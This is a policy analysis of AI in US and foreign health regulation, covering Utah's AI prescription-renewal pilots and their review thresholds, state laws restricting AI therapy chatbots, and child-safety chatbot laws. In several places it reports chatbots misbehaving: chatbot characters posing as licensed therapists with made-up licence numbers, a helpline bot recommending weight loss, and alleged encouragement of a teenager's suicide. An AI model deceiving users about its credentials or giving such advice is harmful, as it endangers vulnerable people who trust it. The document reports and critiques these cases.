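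Accounts of Nolla's review stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one doctor checking each prescription for the first 100 patients, followed by daily reviews and later weekly samples. According to the office, two independent doctors do the initial checks, followed by weekly reviews and later monthly samples of at least 10 percent. After a severe adverse event, the whole service returns to prior review.

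Nolla launched in September 2026, and neither August AI nor Expect Fitness had begun by 8 October. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, Legion signed in mid-March but planned to start by the end of the year. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the three newest pilots could eventually run without a human reviewing each case.

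### What 98 percent agreement proves

The Utah Department of Commerce has published Legion's pass marks. In the first 250 requests, under prior review, the agreement rate must be over 98 percent, so Legion can pass with up to 4 disagreements.

Four disagreements in the first 250 patients is a rate of 1.6 percent, but that could be low by chance. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 4 percent. A system with a true rate of 4 percent would still pass about once in 37 attempts. The test does screen out bad systems, since one that doctors would overrule 10 percent of the time would almost certainly fail.

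Doctors review the next 1,000 requests retrospectively, and agreement must be over 99 percent, which allows up to 9 disagreements. With 9 disagreements, the true disagreement rate could still be about 1.7 percent, or 17 patients in every 1,000, and some of them may have started the new box of medicine before the doctor objects.

A larger sample would narrow these ranges, but agreement with doctors still wouldn't show that the program is safe. If 1 in 200 people who ask for a renewal shouldn't get one, a program that approved everybody would agree with careful doctors 99.5 percent of the time. It would usually pass both of Legion's tests while missing every patient who should have been refused.

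Doctronic has to report agreement separately for the requests its AI accepts and those it denies. This wouldn't directly reveal a program that approves every request, because doctors would still agree with 99.5 percent of its approvals, though a monthly report with no denials should raise suspicion. The more useful measure is how often the AI refuses or escalates requests that doctors would refuse. To measure this precisely, the state would need many more of those requests than 250 ordinary ones contain, or would have to add test cases written for the purpose.

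The doctor and the AI can also both be wrong. If the AI never asks about a new medicine and the patient doesn't mention it, a doctor reading the record of their conversation may approve the renewal too. Automation bias makes this more likely. When the two disagree, the doctor is sometimes the one who is wrong. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study, co-written by the company's founders, that compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations. The leading diagnosis matched in 81 percent of them, and expert reviewers judged the AI better in 36.1 percent of the mismatches they examined. A raw count of disagreements doesn't separate the AI's errors from the doctor's, and it gives a needless refusal of hay fever tablets the same weight as a renewal for someone who has become suicidal.

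Serious harms may be too rare to appear in Legion's first 1,250 cases. If one renewal in 5,000 does serious harm, there is a 78 percent chance that those cases include none, but the same system would seriously harm about 20 people in 100,000 renewals. A common rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the number of cases, so even if none of the 1,250 did serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 400. After the first 1,250 cases, doctors read only a monthly sample, and the state depends largely on patients, pharmacists and the company to report problems.

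### The medical board's call for a halt

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state asking it to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Press reports dated the letter to March 2026, but the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) dated it 20 April. The office's director had explained the pilot at a board meeting in March.

The board's members worried about automatic renewal of drugs that can have side effects or interact with other drugs. They were also angry about how they had learned of the pilot. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, said he and his colleagues heard about it from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board's call in May.

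The state refused within a day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal beforehand, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed it before launch and that the board's role was advisory. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle made a similar point about doctors' oversight in Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

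This was a fair reason not to stop the first phase, in which the AI's output goes through a professional, but it didn't address the board's concern about the later phases, when the AI would act first. The state has since given the board's working group a part in reviewing proposals. The office has also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

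The office also changed the number of reviews. The signed agreement required prior review only for the first 250 patients in total. The office later amended it so that each medication group advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. Early accounts, such as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, said doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which was wrong about the signed agreement but is close to the present rule.

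Before the amendment, blood thinners could have moved to retrospective review with hardly a case checked. The original list had 192 drugs, so 250 patients would have averaged little more than one per drug, and most would probably have been taking the most common ones. If the new groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will check at least 2,250 prescriptions beforehand. But some classes contain very different drugs. One includes antidepressants, melatonin and dementia drugs, so good results with antidepressants could move the dementia drugs into the next phase.

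Few results have been published. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received two monthly reports and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that a user could exploit on purpose, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The update doesn't state how often the AI and doctors agreed, and the office had no solid evidence of benefits yet. The safety results are reassuring, but they come from a phase in which doctors could stop any bad prescription, so they are weak evidence of what would happen without prior review.

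In July, Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon. The pilot's first 12 months ended on 24 October 2026. The law requires the office to decide on an extension before a term expires, but on that date the office's public FAQ still listed any continuation as undecided. It is unclear whether the pilot continued.

### Can a state allow this by itself?

Utah can waive only its own rules. Doctronic's executives consider their AI's work the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Others think the AI is a medical device because it makes decisions about patients' care. The Associated Press reported that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. The agency has sometimes deferred to states on conduct that their laws authorise, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

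The AI's critics seem to have the better legal argument. The federal exemption for decision-support software covers recommendations to professionals, but in the later phases no professional reads most of the output before the patient gets the drug. Nolla's position looks even weaker because its AI also analyses photographs of the patient's skin. In comments to ASCO AI in Oncology, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether Nolla's product is a device and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe the drugs. Keeping a doctor's name on every order may help with the second question, but less so if the doctor hasn't read the order.

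For now the pilots depend on the FDA choosing not to act, and a later commissioner could decide to act. Congress could settle part of the question by passing the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, would let AI systems prescribe FDA-approved drugs if state law also authorised them.

Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies, and Texas has a sandbox that gives them legal protection and limited access to the market. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. A licence could last much longer than a sandbox agreement, so a state would need to decide beforehand what evidence to require for one. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, doesn't oppose AI prescribing but thinks the systems should meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors.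 Utah's pilots could help develop such standards if the state publishes enough of what it learns.

### The patients the pilots leave out

Utah's newer pilots protect vulnerable patients largely by excluding them. Nolla's pilot excludes minors and pregnant women, for example, and Legion's excludes people who are suicidal or need antipsychotics. This makes sense under the harm rule, because the same mistake would harm these patients more.

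But the state's main argument for the sandbox is wider access to care. Doctronic's proposal says that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. A renewal service requires an existing prescription, so it doesn't help people who have never managed to see a doctor. People with psychosis, who may wait just as long for an appointment, benefit at most indirectly. The state expects that automating simple renewals will free clinicians for harder cases, but the office's update on Doctronic has no evidence of this yet.

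Patients who do qualify may also lose a useful visit to the doctor. Stanford Law School observed that doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring a patient in and check on other problems. The woman on sertraline might be glad to skip that visit, but her doctor might then miss that she has stopped sleeping. The pilots limit this risk by capping how many times she can renew before seeing a clinician.

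Doctronic's agreement mostly excludes drugs rather than people. It sets no minimum or maximum age, and its list includes donepezil and memantine, which treat dementia. A patient taking either drug would have to report side effects and other medicines accurately, or have someone else do it. The AI should escalate if the patient's answers conflict with their records, but the patient could also forget something that isn't in them. Requiring a carer or doctor to confirm the answers of anyone taking either drug would add little work.

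Excluding minors also limits what the state can learn. Utah runs these pilots to find out how to rewrite its laws, and legislators will learn very little about teenagers, among whom acne is common, from a year of treating healthy adults. The office could let 16- and 17-year-olds into Nolla's pilot with a parent's consent and keep them under prior review throughout, with a doctor approving each prescription before it took effect. The state would then have some evidence about minors before it decided whether to exclude them.

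## Which parts of therapy and crisis support may AI do?

Prior review can work for a prescription, but in talking therapy the conversation is the treatment, and a therapist who had to approve each of an AI system's replies beforehand would save little work by using it. Several states have responded by reserving conversation with clients for people and treating the rest of a therapist's work separately.

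### What Illinois lets a therapist hand over

The model for many of these laws is the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025. It uses three categories:

- Administrative support means scheduling, reminders, billing and messages about logistics.
- Supplementary support means other help for the therapist that doesn't involve therapeutic communication, such as keeping therapy notes, analysing anonymised data on clients' progress and finding referrals.
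- Therapeutic communication means any interaction in a clinical or professional setting that aims to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural concerns. It includes offering reassurance or empathy to a person in distress.

A licensed therapist may use AI for administrative and supplementary support, and she remains fully responsible for what it produces. Even under her supervision, the AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients directly, or detect emotions or mental states. It may produce treatment plans and recommendations only if she reviews and approves them.

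A therapist who records or transcribes a session and uses AI for supplementary support needs the client's written consent. She must tell the client in writing that she will use AI and for what purpose, and the client can withdraw consent later. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. A therapist who types her own notes and has AI tidy them needs no consent under this rule, although the software may receive the same private information.

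Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) and Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195*, a 2026 law, classify some of the same tasks differently.

| May a therapist let AI do this? | Illinois | Nevada | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind a client of an appointment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write session notes | Yes, with written consent if she records or transcribes the session | Yes, if she checks their accuracy | Yes, with her review, and written consent to any recording |
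| Track a client's mood | Unclear for the client's own ratings; no if the software detects the mood | Probably not | Yes, with her review |
| Draft a treatment plan | Yes, if she approves it | Probably not | Yes, if she approves it |
| Send a comforting reply | No | No | Only while she takes part live |

Mood tracking is the hardest of these tasks to classify in Illinois. Software that only graphs a client's own nightly mood ratings doesn't detect anything. But the Act's example of permitted analysis involves anonymised data, which doesn't obviously cover a graph of one named client for her own therapist. If the software infers from her messages that she is getting worse, it is detecting a mental state, and the therapist may not allow that even if only the therapist sees the result. This ban is odd, because a warning to a therapist is professional-mediated use and could prompt her to phone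 a client in danger. The Colorado General Assembly left out this ban and expressly allowed mood scales, intake questionnaires and sleep tracking.

In Illinois, an AI may draft a whole treatment plan for a therapist to approve, but apparently not a comforting message for her to edit, because the support AI is permitted to provide can't involve therapeutic communication. That restriction makes sense for live replies, which nobody can check in time. It is harder to defend for drafts, since the therapist can check a short message at least as well as a treatment plan.

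These limits don't apply to psychiatrists because the Act excludes physicians from its definition of a licensed professional. *Governing AI for Mental Health* (Aldhalimi, 2026) points out that when a psychologist and a psychiatrist see the same patient, the psychologist takes the greater legal risk by using an AI tool. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

### Nevada and Utah regulate the product

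Nevada's law is stricter with clinicians, including psychiatrists, and lets them use AI only for administrative support. It also bars AI companies from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Companies may not claim or imply that a system can provide such care, or call it a therapist, counsellor or doctor.

Utah, unlike Nevada, allows companies to run mental health chatbots if they meet certain duties under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), in force since May 2025. The law covers generative AI that holds conversations like those with a therapist, if the company claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help someone manage a mental health condition. It doesn't cover scripted meditations or software that only matches people with a human therapist.

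The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first use, when a user returns after a week away, and whenever a user asks. The company may not sell users' health information or anything they type, or use what they type to choose which products to advertise to them. It can share health information only in limited cases, such as when a user's doctor requests it with the user's consent.

None of these duties improves the chatbot's advice. The law's safety provisions are optional, but a company that wants a defence if the state accuses it of practising therapy without a licence must have filed a written safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy has to describe how licensed therapists take part in developing the chatbot, how the chatbot responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm, and how the company puts users' safety ahead of engagement and profit.

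The policy must also describe tests to ensure that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. This standard is demanding, but the law gives no method for measuring either risk. Aldhalimi similarly objects that the law defines the therapists' role so vaguely that a company could comply with very little clinical input. A company that doesn't want the defence doesn't have to involve clinicians at all.

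### What the states did in 2026

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada and five states that passed laws in 2026. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) gives the dates of those laws, and *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* (Hooper Lundy) covers Nebraska, which isn't on Ruder's list.

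| State | Enacted in 2026 | Rule for companies | Closest 2025 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | 1 April | May not present an AI system as a qualified mental health professional | Nevada's rule on claims |
| Maine | 13 April | May not offer therapy unless a licensed professional provides it | Illinois |
| Nebraska | 14 April | Must disclose that a chatbot is AI, and may not present it as designed to provide professional mental health care | Utah on disclosure, Nevada on claims |
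| Colorado | 3 June | May not claim that an AI system provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a licensed professional | Nevada on claims, Illinois for therapists |
| Vermont | 17 June | May not offer mental health services unless a professional provides them | Illinois, with more exceptions |
| Rhode Island | 22 June | May not offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | Illinois |

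Rhode Island's law copies the structure of the Illinois Act almost word for word, according to *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a tracker from an app company. The tracker lists the law as already in force, but Becker's Behavioral Health gives a start date of 1 January 2027.

Some of these laws are not strictly bans. In Tennessee and Colorado, the new rules for companies restrict what they claim about a chatbot, so a company that avoids the restricted claims could still let it discuss a user's depression. Colorado also exempts journaling, coaching, therapeutic homework, safety planning and other wellness tools, as long as they don't diagnose or treat disorders and they carry a clear disclosure that they don't replace clinical care.

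Colorado, unlike other states, allows an AI system to converse therapeutically with a client while the therapist takes part in real time. Reviewing the conversation later isn't enough under the law. The client still uses the AI directly, but the therapist can step in within seconds. This saves the therapist no time, so it won't help anyone who is waiting for a therapist.

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lets a professional use AI tools that comply with federal privacy law if she "reviews and approves any mental health services". This could mean approving each reply or the treatment as a whole. Therapists in Vermont can offer clients a live chatbot, as in the FDA's TEMPO pilot, only if approving the treatment as a whole is enough. A state advisory council must report on AI in mental health care by 15 January 2027, and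 it should settle which meaning applies.

Unlike Illinois, both states also made exceptions for products under FDA oversight. Vermont's covers products that the FDA has authorised, cleared or approved, if a professional prescribes or recommends them. Colorado's extends to products that the FDA has chosen not to regulate actively, but the product must not treat mental health disorders. Colorado's exception therefore seems to leave out the products that most need it. Limbic's voice agent from that pilot might otherwise qualify, but it treats depression and anxiety.

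California nearly joined these states. Its bill would have barred companion chatbots from providing therapy and limited therapists' use of AI much as Illinois does (Becker's Behavioral Health, *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk*). The Assembly passed the bill 74–1 and the Senate 40–0 in their final votes, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026).

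### What happened when patients tried it

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reports the main randomised evidence on whether generative AI can do the part of therapy that Illinois reserves for people. The researchers tested Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth, with 210 American adults who had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

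The researchers measured symptoms after four and eight weeks. The Therabot group improved more than the waiting-list group, by 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating concerns. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. Participants spent more than six hours with the chatbot on average, and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a therapist.

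Participants in the trial talked to Therabot directly, and staff reviewed the conversations afterwards. Staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written, such as medical advice. They had to do this even though the trial excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic.

These are good results for a supervised chatbot used by adults with no such acute risks. But the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, where people get no attention and know it, so it doesn't show that Therabot works as well as a therapist. It also can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the staff monitoring it, and it provides no direct evidence about 16-year-olds.

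Further trials would be easier to run in Colorado and Vermont, which exempt studies that an ethics board oversees, than in Illinois, where the Act has no research exception. A licensed therapist in Illinois who helped run a trial like this one might violate the Act by allowing an AI system to engage in therapeutic communication.

### How crisis lines divide the work

Crisis lines had already divided the work in a similar way, using AI to train counsellors and decide whom to answer first while people handled the conversations. In 2021 the Trevor Project, a US crisis service for LGBTQ young people, introduced a simulator in which trainees practise by text with an AI that plays a distressed teenager. If the AI plays the part badly, an instructor can correct what the trainee learned before the trainee talks to anyone at risk.

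Crisis Text Line, which supports people by text message, has used machine learning to move those at the highest risk of suicide to the front of the queue. This is direct use, because anyone the software ranks too low waits longer and no counsellor has approved the ranking. But answering people in order of arrival can also do harm, since someone about to take an overdose may wait behind people with milder problems. The software should therefore be judged by whether it shortens the wait for those in most danger. Illinois law might bar a licensed therapist from using it at all, because estimating suicide risk from a message arguably means detecting a mental state.

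In the best-known attempt to go further, the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, announced in 2023 that it would close its helpline, which was staffed by people, but continue to offer a chatbot called Tessa. It withdrew Tessa at the end of May after users reported that the chatbot had recommended cutting calories and losing weight, which is dangerous advice for someone with an eating disorder.

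Researchers designed and tested Tessa with scripted answers, but the company operating it later added generative AI. Utah's definition of a mental health chatbot, written two years later, excludes tools that give only scripted output. Utah's law would therefore not cover a chatbot like Tessa until a software update added generative AI. Even then, the company would have to test the new version only if it wanted the legal defence.

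### Should the conversation stay human?

Professional bodies have campaigned for the stricter laws. *AI regulation in Nevada*, by the state's social workers' association (NASW-NV), argues that platforms were claiming to offer therapy without credentials, oversight or accountability. A health workers' union and associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists sponsored California's bill, according to the California Legislature's *Mental health professionals*. These groups have an interest in keeping out a cheap competitor, but they may still be right.

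Chatbots that claim false credentials are a good reason to ban such claims, as Tennessee did, but not to stop a therapist from offering her client a chatbot that both of them know is a chatbot. The Consumer Federation of America complained to regulators in all 50 states about chatbot characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio that posed as licensed therapists, gave made-up licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a character that claimed to be a psychiatrist and offered to assess whether medication might help (Lopopolo, 2026, *U.S. states are all over the map*). The state relied on its existing medical licensing law.

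The argument for banning that too is that therapy depends on a human relationship. A piece in the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, says that facial expressions, pauses and physical cues build trust and inform a clinician's judgement. A text chatbot misses nearly all of these, but so does a human therapist working by text. The Therabot participants' ratings suggest people can feel a bond without such cues. But the ratings don't show whether a therapist in the room would have noticed something the chatbot missed, which matters more than the bond when a client is suicidal.

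Critics reply that the bans fall on the wrong products. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada could deny its residents a new form of safe and effective treatment. Companies still have to prove that their products are safe and effective, but a ban makes that harder. Aldhalimi objects that Illinois treats an FDA-vetted device as no safer than an unvetted one, and that patients can leave the clinic and use an unregulated chatbot. Popular Science's *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* (2025) raised the second problem soon after the Act passed. Aldhalimi cites a survey of 1,058 American adolescents and young adults in which 13 percent had asked generative AI for mental health advice.

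The laws do mostly leave general chatbots alone:

- Illinois bans offering therapy, and exempts self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy. A general chatbot that its company doesn't market as therapy probably falls outside the ban, though the Act defines therapy broadly enough for the state to argue otherwise.
- Nevada's ban covers systems specifically programmed to provide care, which a general assistant isn't. The rule on claims still applies to its maker.
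- Colorado, Tennessee and Nebraska restrict how companies present a chatbot, whatever its purpose.
- Utah's test is partly what a reasonable person would believe the chatbot can do. That might cover a general chatbot that talks like a therapist, even if its maker never advertised it as one.

Companion-chatbot laws fill part of the gap. For example, if a user shows signs of self-harm, New York requires the AI companion to refer them to crisis services. These laws cover emergencies but little of the conversation in the weeks before.

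The result in Illinois is hard to defend. Suppose the man in sudden crisis is already seeing a psychologist. The law forbids her to give him a chatbot to talk to between sessions, even one that was tested in a trial and whose conversations she reads every morning. Yet he can open a general chatbot on his phone at three that night, and she may never learn what it told him. Illinois could keep its ban on unsupervised AI therapy and still let her offer the tested chatbot if the state required evidence from trials, immediate escalation to someone on duty at that hour, and regular review of the conversations. It would also have to drop the ban on detecting mental states, because the chatbot must be able to recognise a crisis in order to escalate it.

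## What may a chatbot do with a child?

Laws on children's online safety rarely require a professional to take part when a chatbot talks to a child. States that restrict AI therapy reserve some conversations for licensed professionals, but child-safety laws mostly regulate the chatbot itself. They may limit its design or how it relates to the child, for example by capping her daily use or forbidding it to call itself her friend. Some also require escalation to someone else, usually a parent or a crisis line, when she seems to be in danger.

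Children now use chatbots too much for any profession to check each reply. The UK communications regulator Ofcom reports that eight in ten UK children use them, compared with two thirds of adults, and that both groups turn to them for companionship (*Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 2026). In the United States, the research organisation RAND found that 19.2 percent of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed (reported in Yanes, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, 2026).

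### The lawsuits behind the laws

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. His parents sued its maker, OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him, and the company denied responsibility for his death. California named its new law after him, and his parents also campaigned for New York's, according to Stanciuc's *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026).

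Politicians often state the parents' claim as fact. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, who co-wrote the Californian law, says that Adam died "after coaching by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* still described the link as the family's allegation when the New York Assembly passed its bill. According to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*, Character.AI and Google settled several other suits over minors' use of chatbots, some involving deaths. A settlement does not establish whether the chatbot caused the harm.

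In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it broke consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). At the end of that month these were still allegations.

Lawsuits can't show how often chatbots harm children, because conversations that help don't lead to lawsuits. Legislators can prohibit chatbots from encouraging suicide without knowing how often harm occurs, because encouraging suicide has no benefit. They need better evidence for rules about chatbots befriending or praising children, because friendship and praise may help some of them.

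### New York bans twelve features

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The law calls such a system a "covered AI companion", but the definition includes general assistants that were not designed as companions.

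The law lists twelve unsafe features. With a user under 18, the chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character, or deceive the child about being a machine without feelings;
- claim a personal or professional relationship with the child or the role of an authority figure, or simulate companionship in any other way that the attorney general prohibits by regulation;
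- offer personal opinions or emotional appeals, flatter the child, ask unprompted questions about her feelings, or put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails;
- use what she revealed about her health, well-being or personal life more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session;
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse, encourage her to keep secrets, isolate herself or avoid help from professionals and other adults, or produce sexually explicit material.

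The law exempts customer-service chatbots, companies' internal systems, and tools for research, technical help or efficiency that can't respond on any other topic. A homework tool that can't discuss anything else might qualify, though it isn't clear that teaching algebra counts as research assistance.

Chatbots supervised by a professional are not exempt. If a psychologist gave a teenage client a chatbot to use between sessions, it still would not be allowed to ask her unprompted how she was feeling or to use what she had told it the week before.

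A company may offer the banned features only to users it has verified are adults, so users of unknown age also get the restricted version. It can accept a user's word that she is a child. It must offer more than one way to verify age, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must then delete the data it collected for the check, unless another law requires keeping it. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

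### California limits time and requires audits

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a follow-up bill, describes the law's rules. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

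The second law, SB 1119, requires risk assessments and independent audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and the full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). SB 1119 keeps SB 243's crisis protocol for all users but replaces its duties towards minors. Both laws define a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A general assistant probably meets that definition even if most people use it for work.

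Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot that children may use, the operator must write an assessment of the risks to them and act to reduce those risks. It must also publish a child safety policy. An outside auditor must check its compliance by 1 January 2029, or before release if that is later, and then every two years. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032. A start-up group had objected that the bill would cost small companies disproportionately. But this delay probably covers many specialist companion apps, the products most clearly built to form relationships.

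For children, the default settings turn off push notifications and most memory of past conversations, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing certain things. California's list of these overlaps with New York's, but many of its items are narrower. For example, it covers praise that is excessive for the context, while New York bans all flattery. The chatbot may not express romantic interest, claim a special understanding of the child or encourage her to rely on it for emotional support. It also may not try to diagnose or treat her, unless it was designed for that and the FDA regulates it as a medical device.

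If a child expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must refer her to a crisis service. If it decides that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

- notify the parent, if the accounts are linked and doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child that it is doing so;
- give the child a quick way to connect directly to a crisis helpline.

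Padilla's office said the law requires operators to notify a parent when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, but the signed text lets them choose the helpline instead. Under the June version, operators would have notified linked parents by default within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm.

Most of these duties start on 1 July 2027. But the section that removes SB 243's duties towards minors has no delayed start, so it probably takes effect on 1 January, as most new Californian laws do. That would leave six months in which neither law seems to require break reminders for children, which looks like a drafting mistake.

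### Britain and Australia start from content and data

According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it is part of a service that lets users share content with each other, searches more than one website or database, or publishes pornography. The Act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, answers without searching and can't generate pornography. A child could use two almost identical chatbots, and the Act would protect her from harmful content only on the one that searches the web.

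A government consultation on closing this gap opened on 8 December 2026 and runs until 26 January 2027. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) gives the recent example of Ofcom, which opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made by its chatbot Grok but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. The proposals would extend the Act's duties on illegal content, which includes encouraging suicide. They wouldn't affect a chatbot that only makes a child dependent on it, because that isn't illegal.

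The British government also plans to keep under-18s off chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content, and to stop other chatbots from offering them sexual role-play. It set out these plans in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), its July response to a national consultation. It will also require breaks for chatbot users under 18, according to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026). Teenagers could still use mainstream chatbots. Critics worry that a ban aimed at sexual or romantic chatbots would miss general companion apps that foster emotional dependency, the law firm CMS reports.

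The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, also called the Children's Code, applies more broadly, to most online services that children are likely to use, including standalone chatbots and products intended for adults. The code is about personal data. Companies must put the child's interests first, collect no more data than they need, set privacy high by default and show the child an obvious sign if a parent is monitoring her. The code can therefore restrict what a chatbot stores about a child's sadness, but it has much less to do with how the chatbot answers her.

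In September 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, announced rules for chatbots that encourage suicide or hold sexually explicit conversations (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots Are 'Clear Danger' to Kids, Australian Watchdog Says*, 2025). The rules are industry codes, in force since March 2026. They require services, including companion chatbots, to protect children from sexual material and from material that promotes self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, with age checks where the risk is high. Olunrewaju's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* describes Australia, the UK, California and New York as regulating categories of generated content. That description fits Australia well, but California and New York now also regulate the relationship between chatbot and child.

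### Homework, friendship, then self-harm

Suppose a 14-year-old asks a general chatbot for help with a history essay. Then she writes that nobody at school talks to her, and asks the chatbot to be her friend. Later in the conversation, she mentions that she has been hurting herself. The table shows the main rules for each message under California law as it will stand from July 2027.

| Regime | What brings the chatbot under it | Homework | Friendship | Self-harm |
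|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Ongoing, adaptive conversation | Allowed, without flattery or personal opinions | May reply kindly, but not claim to be her friend | May not encourage it; an earlier law requires AI companions to refer her to crisis services |
| California | Ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Allowed, within the time limits | May chat, but not encourage her to rely on it emotionally | Must refer her to a crisis service; further steps if the danger is imminent |
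| UK Online Safety Act | User sharing, search or pornography | No specific limit | No specific limit | If covered, must protect her from content that encourages it |
| UK Children's Code | Children are likely to use it | Limits on her data | Limits on her data | Limits on her data; no duty to alert anyone |
| Australian codes | Type of service and the material it can produce | No specific limit | Mainly limits on sexual material | Must protect her from material that promotes it |

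New York's law causes the most problems for homework help. A chatbot that answers questions as Abraham Lincoln is suggesting that it is a human character. Telling a child that it finds her opening paragraph weak might count as a personal opinion, and "brilliant work" might count as flattery. In California the same replies would probably be lawful, but the time she spends on her essay would count towards the two-hour limit, which depends on what the chatbot can do, not on what she uses it for.

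When she asks for a friend, both states still allow the chatbot to talk to her. It can suggest ways to meet people or encourage her to talk to an adult she trusts. Neither state requires it to tell anyone that she is lonely. That seems right, since a child who expected the chatbot to tell her parents might stop talking about her loneliness.

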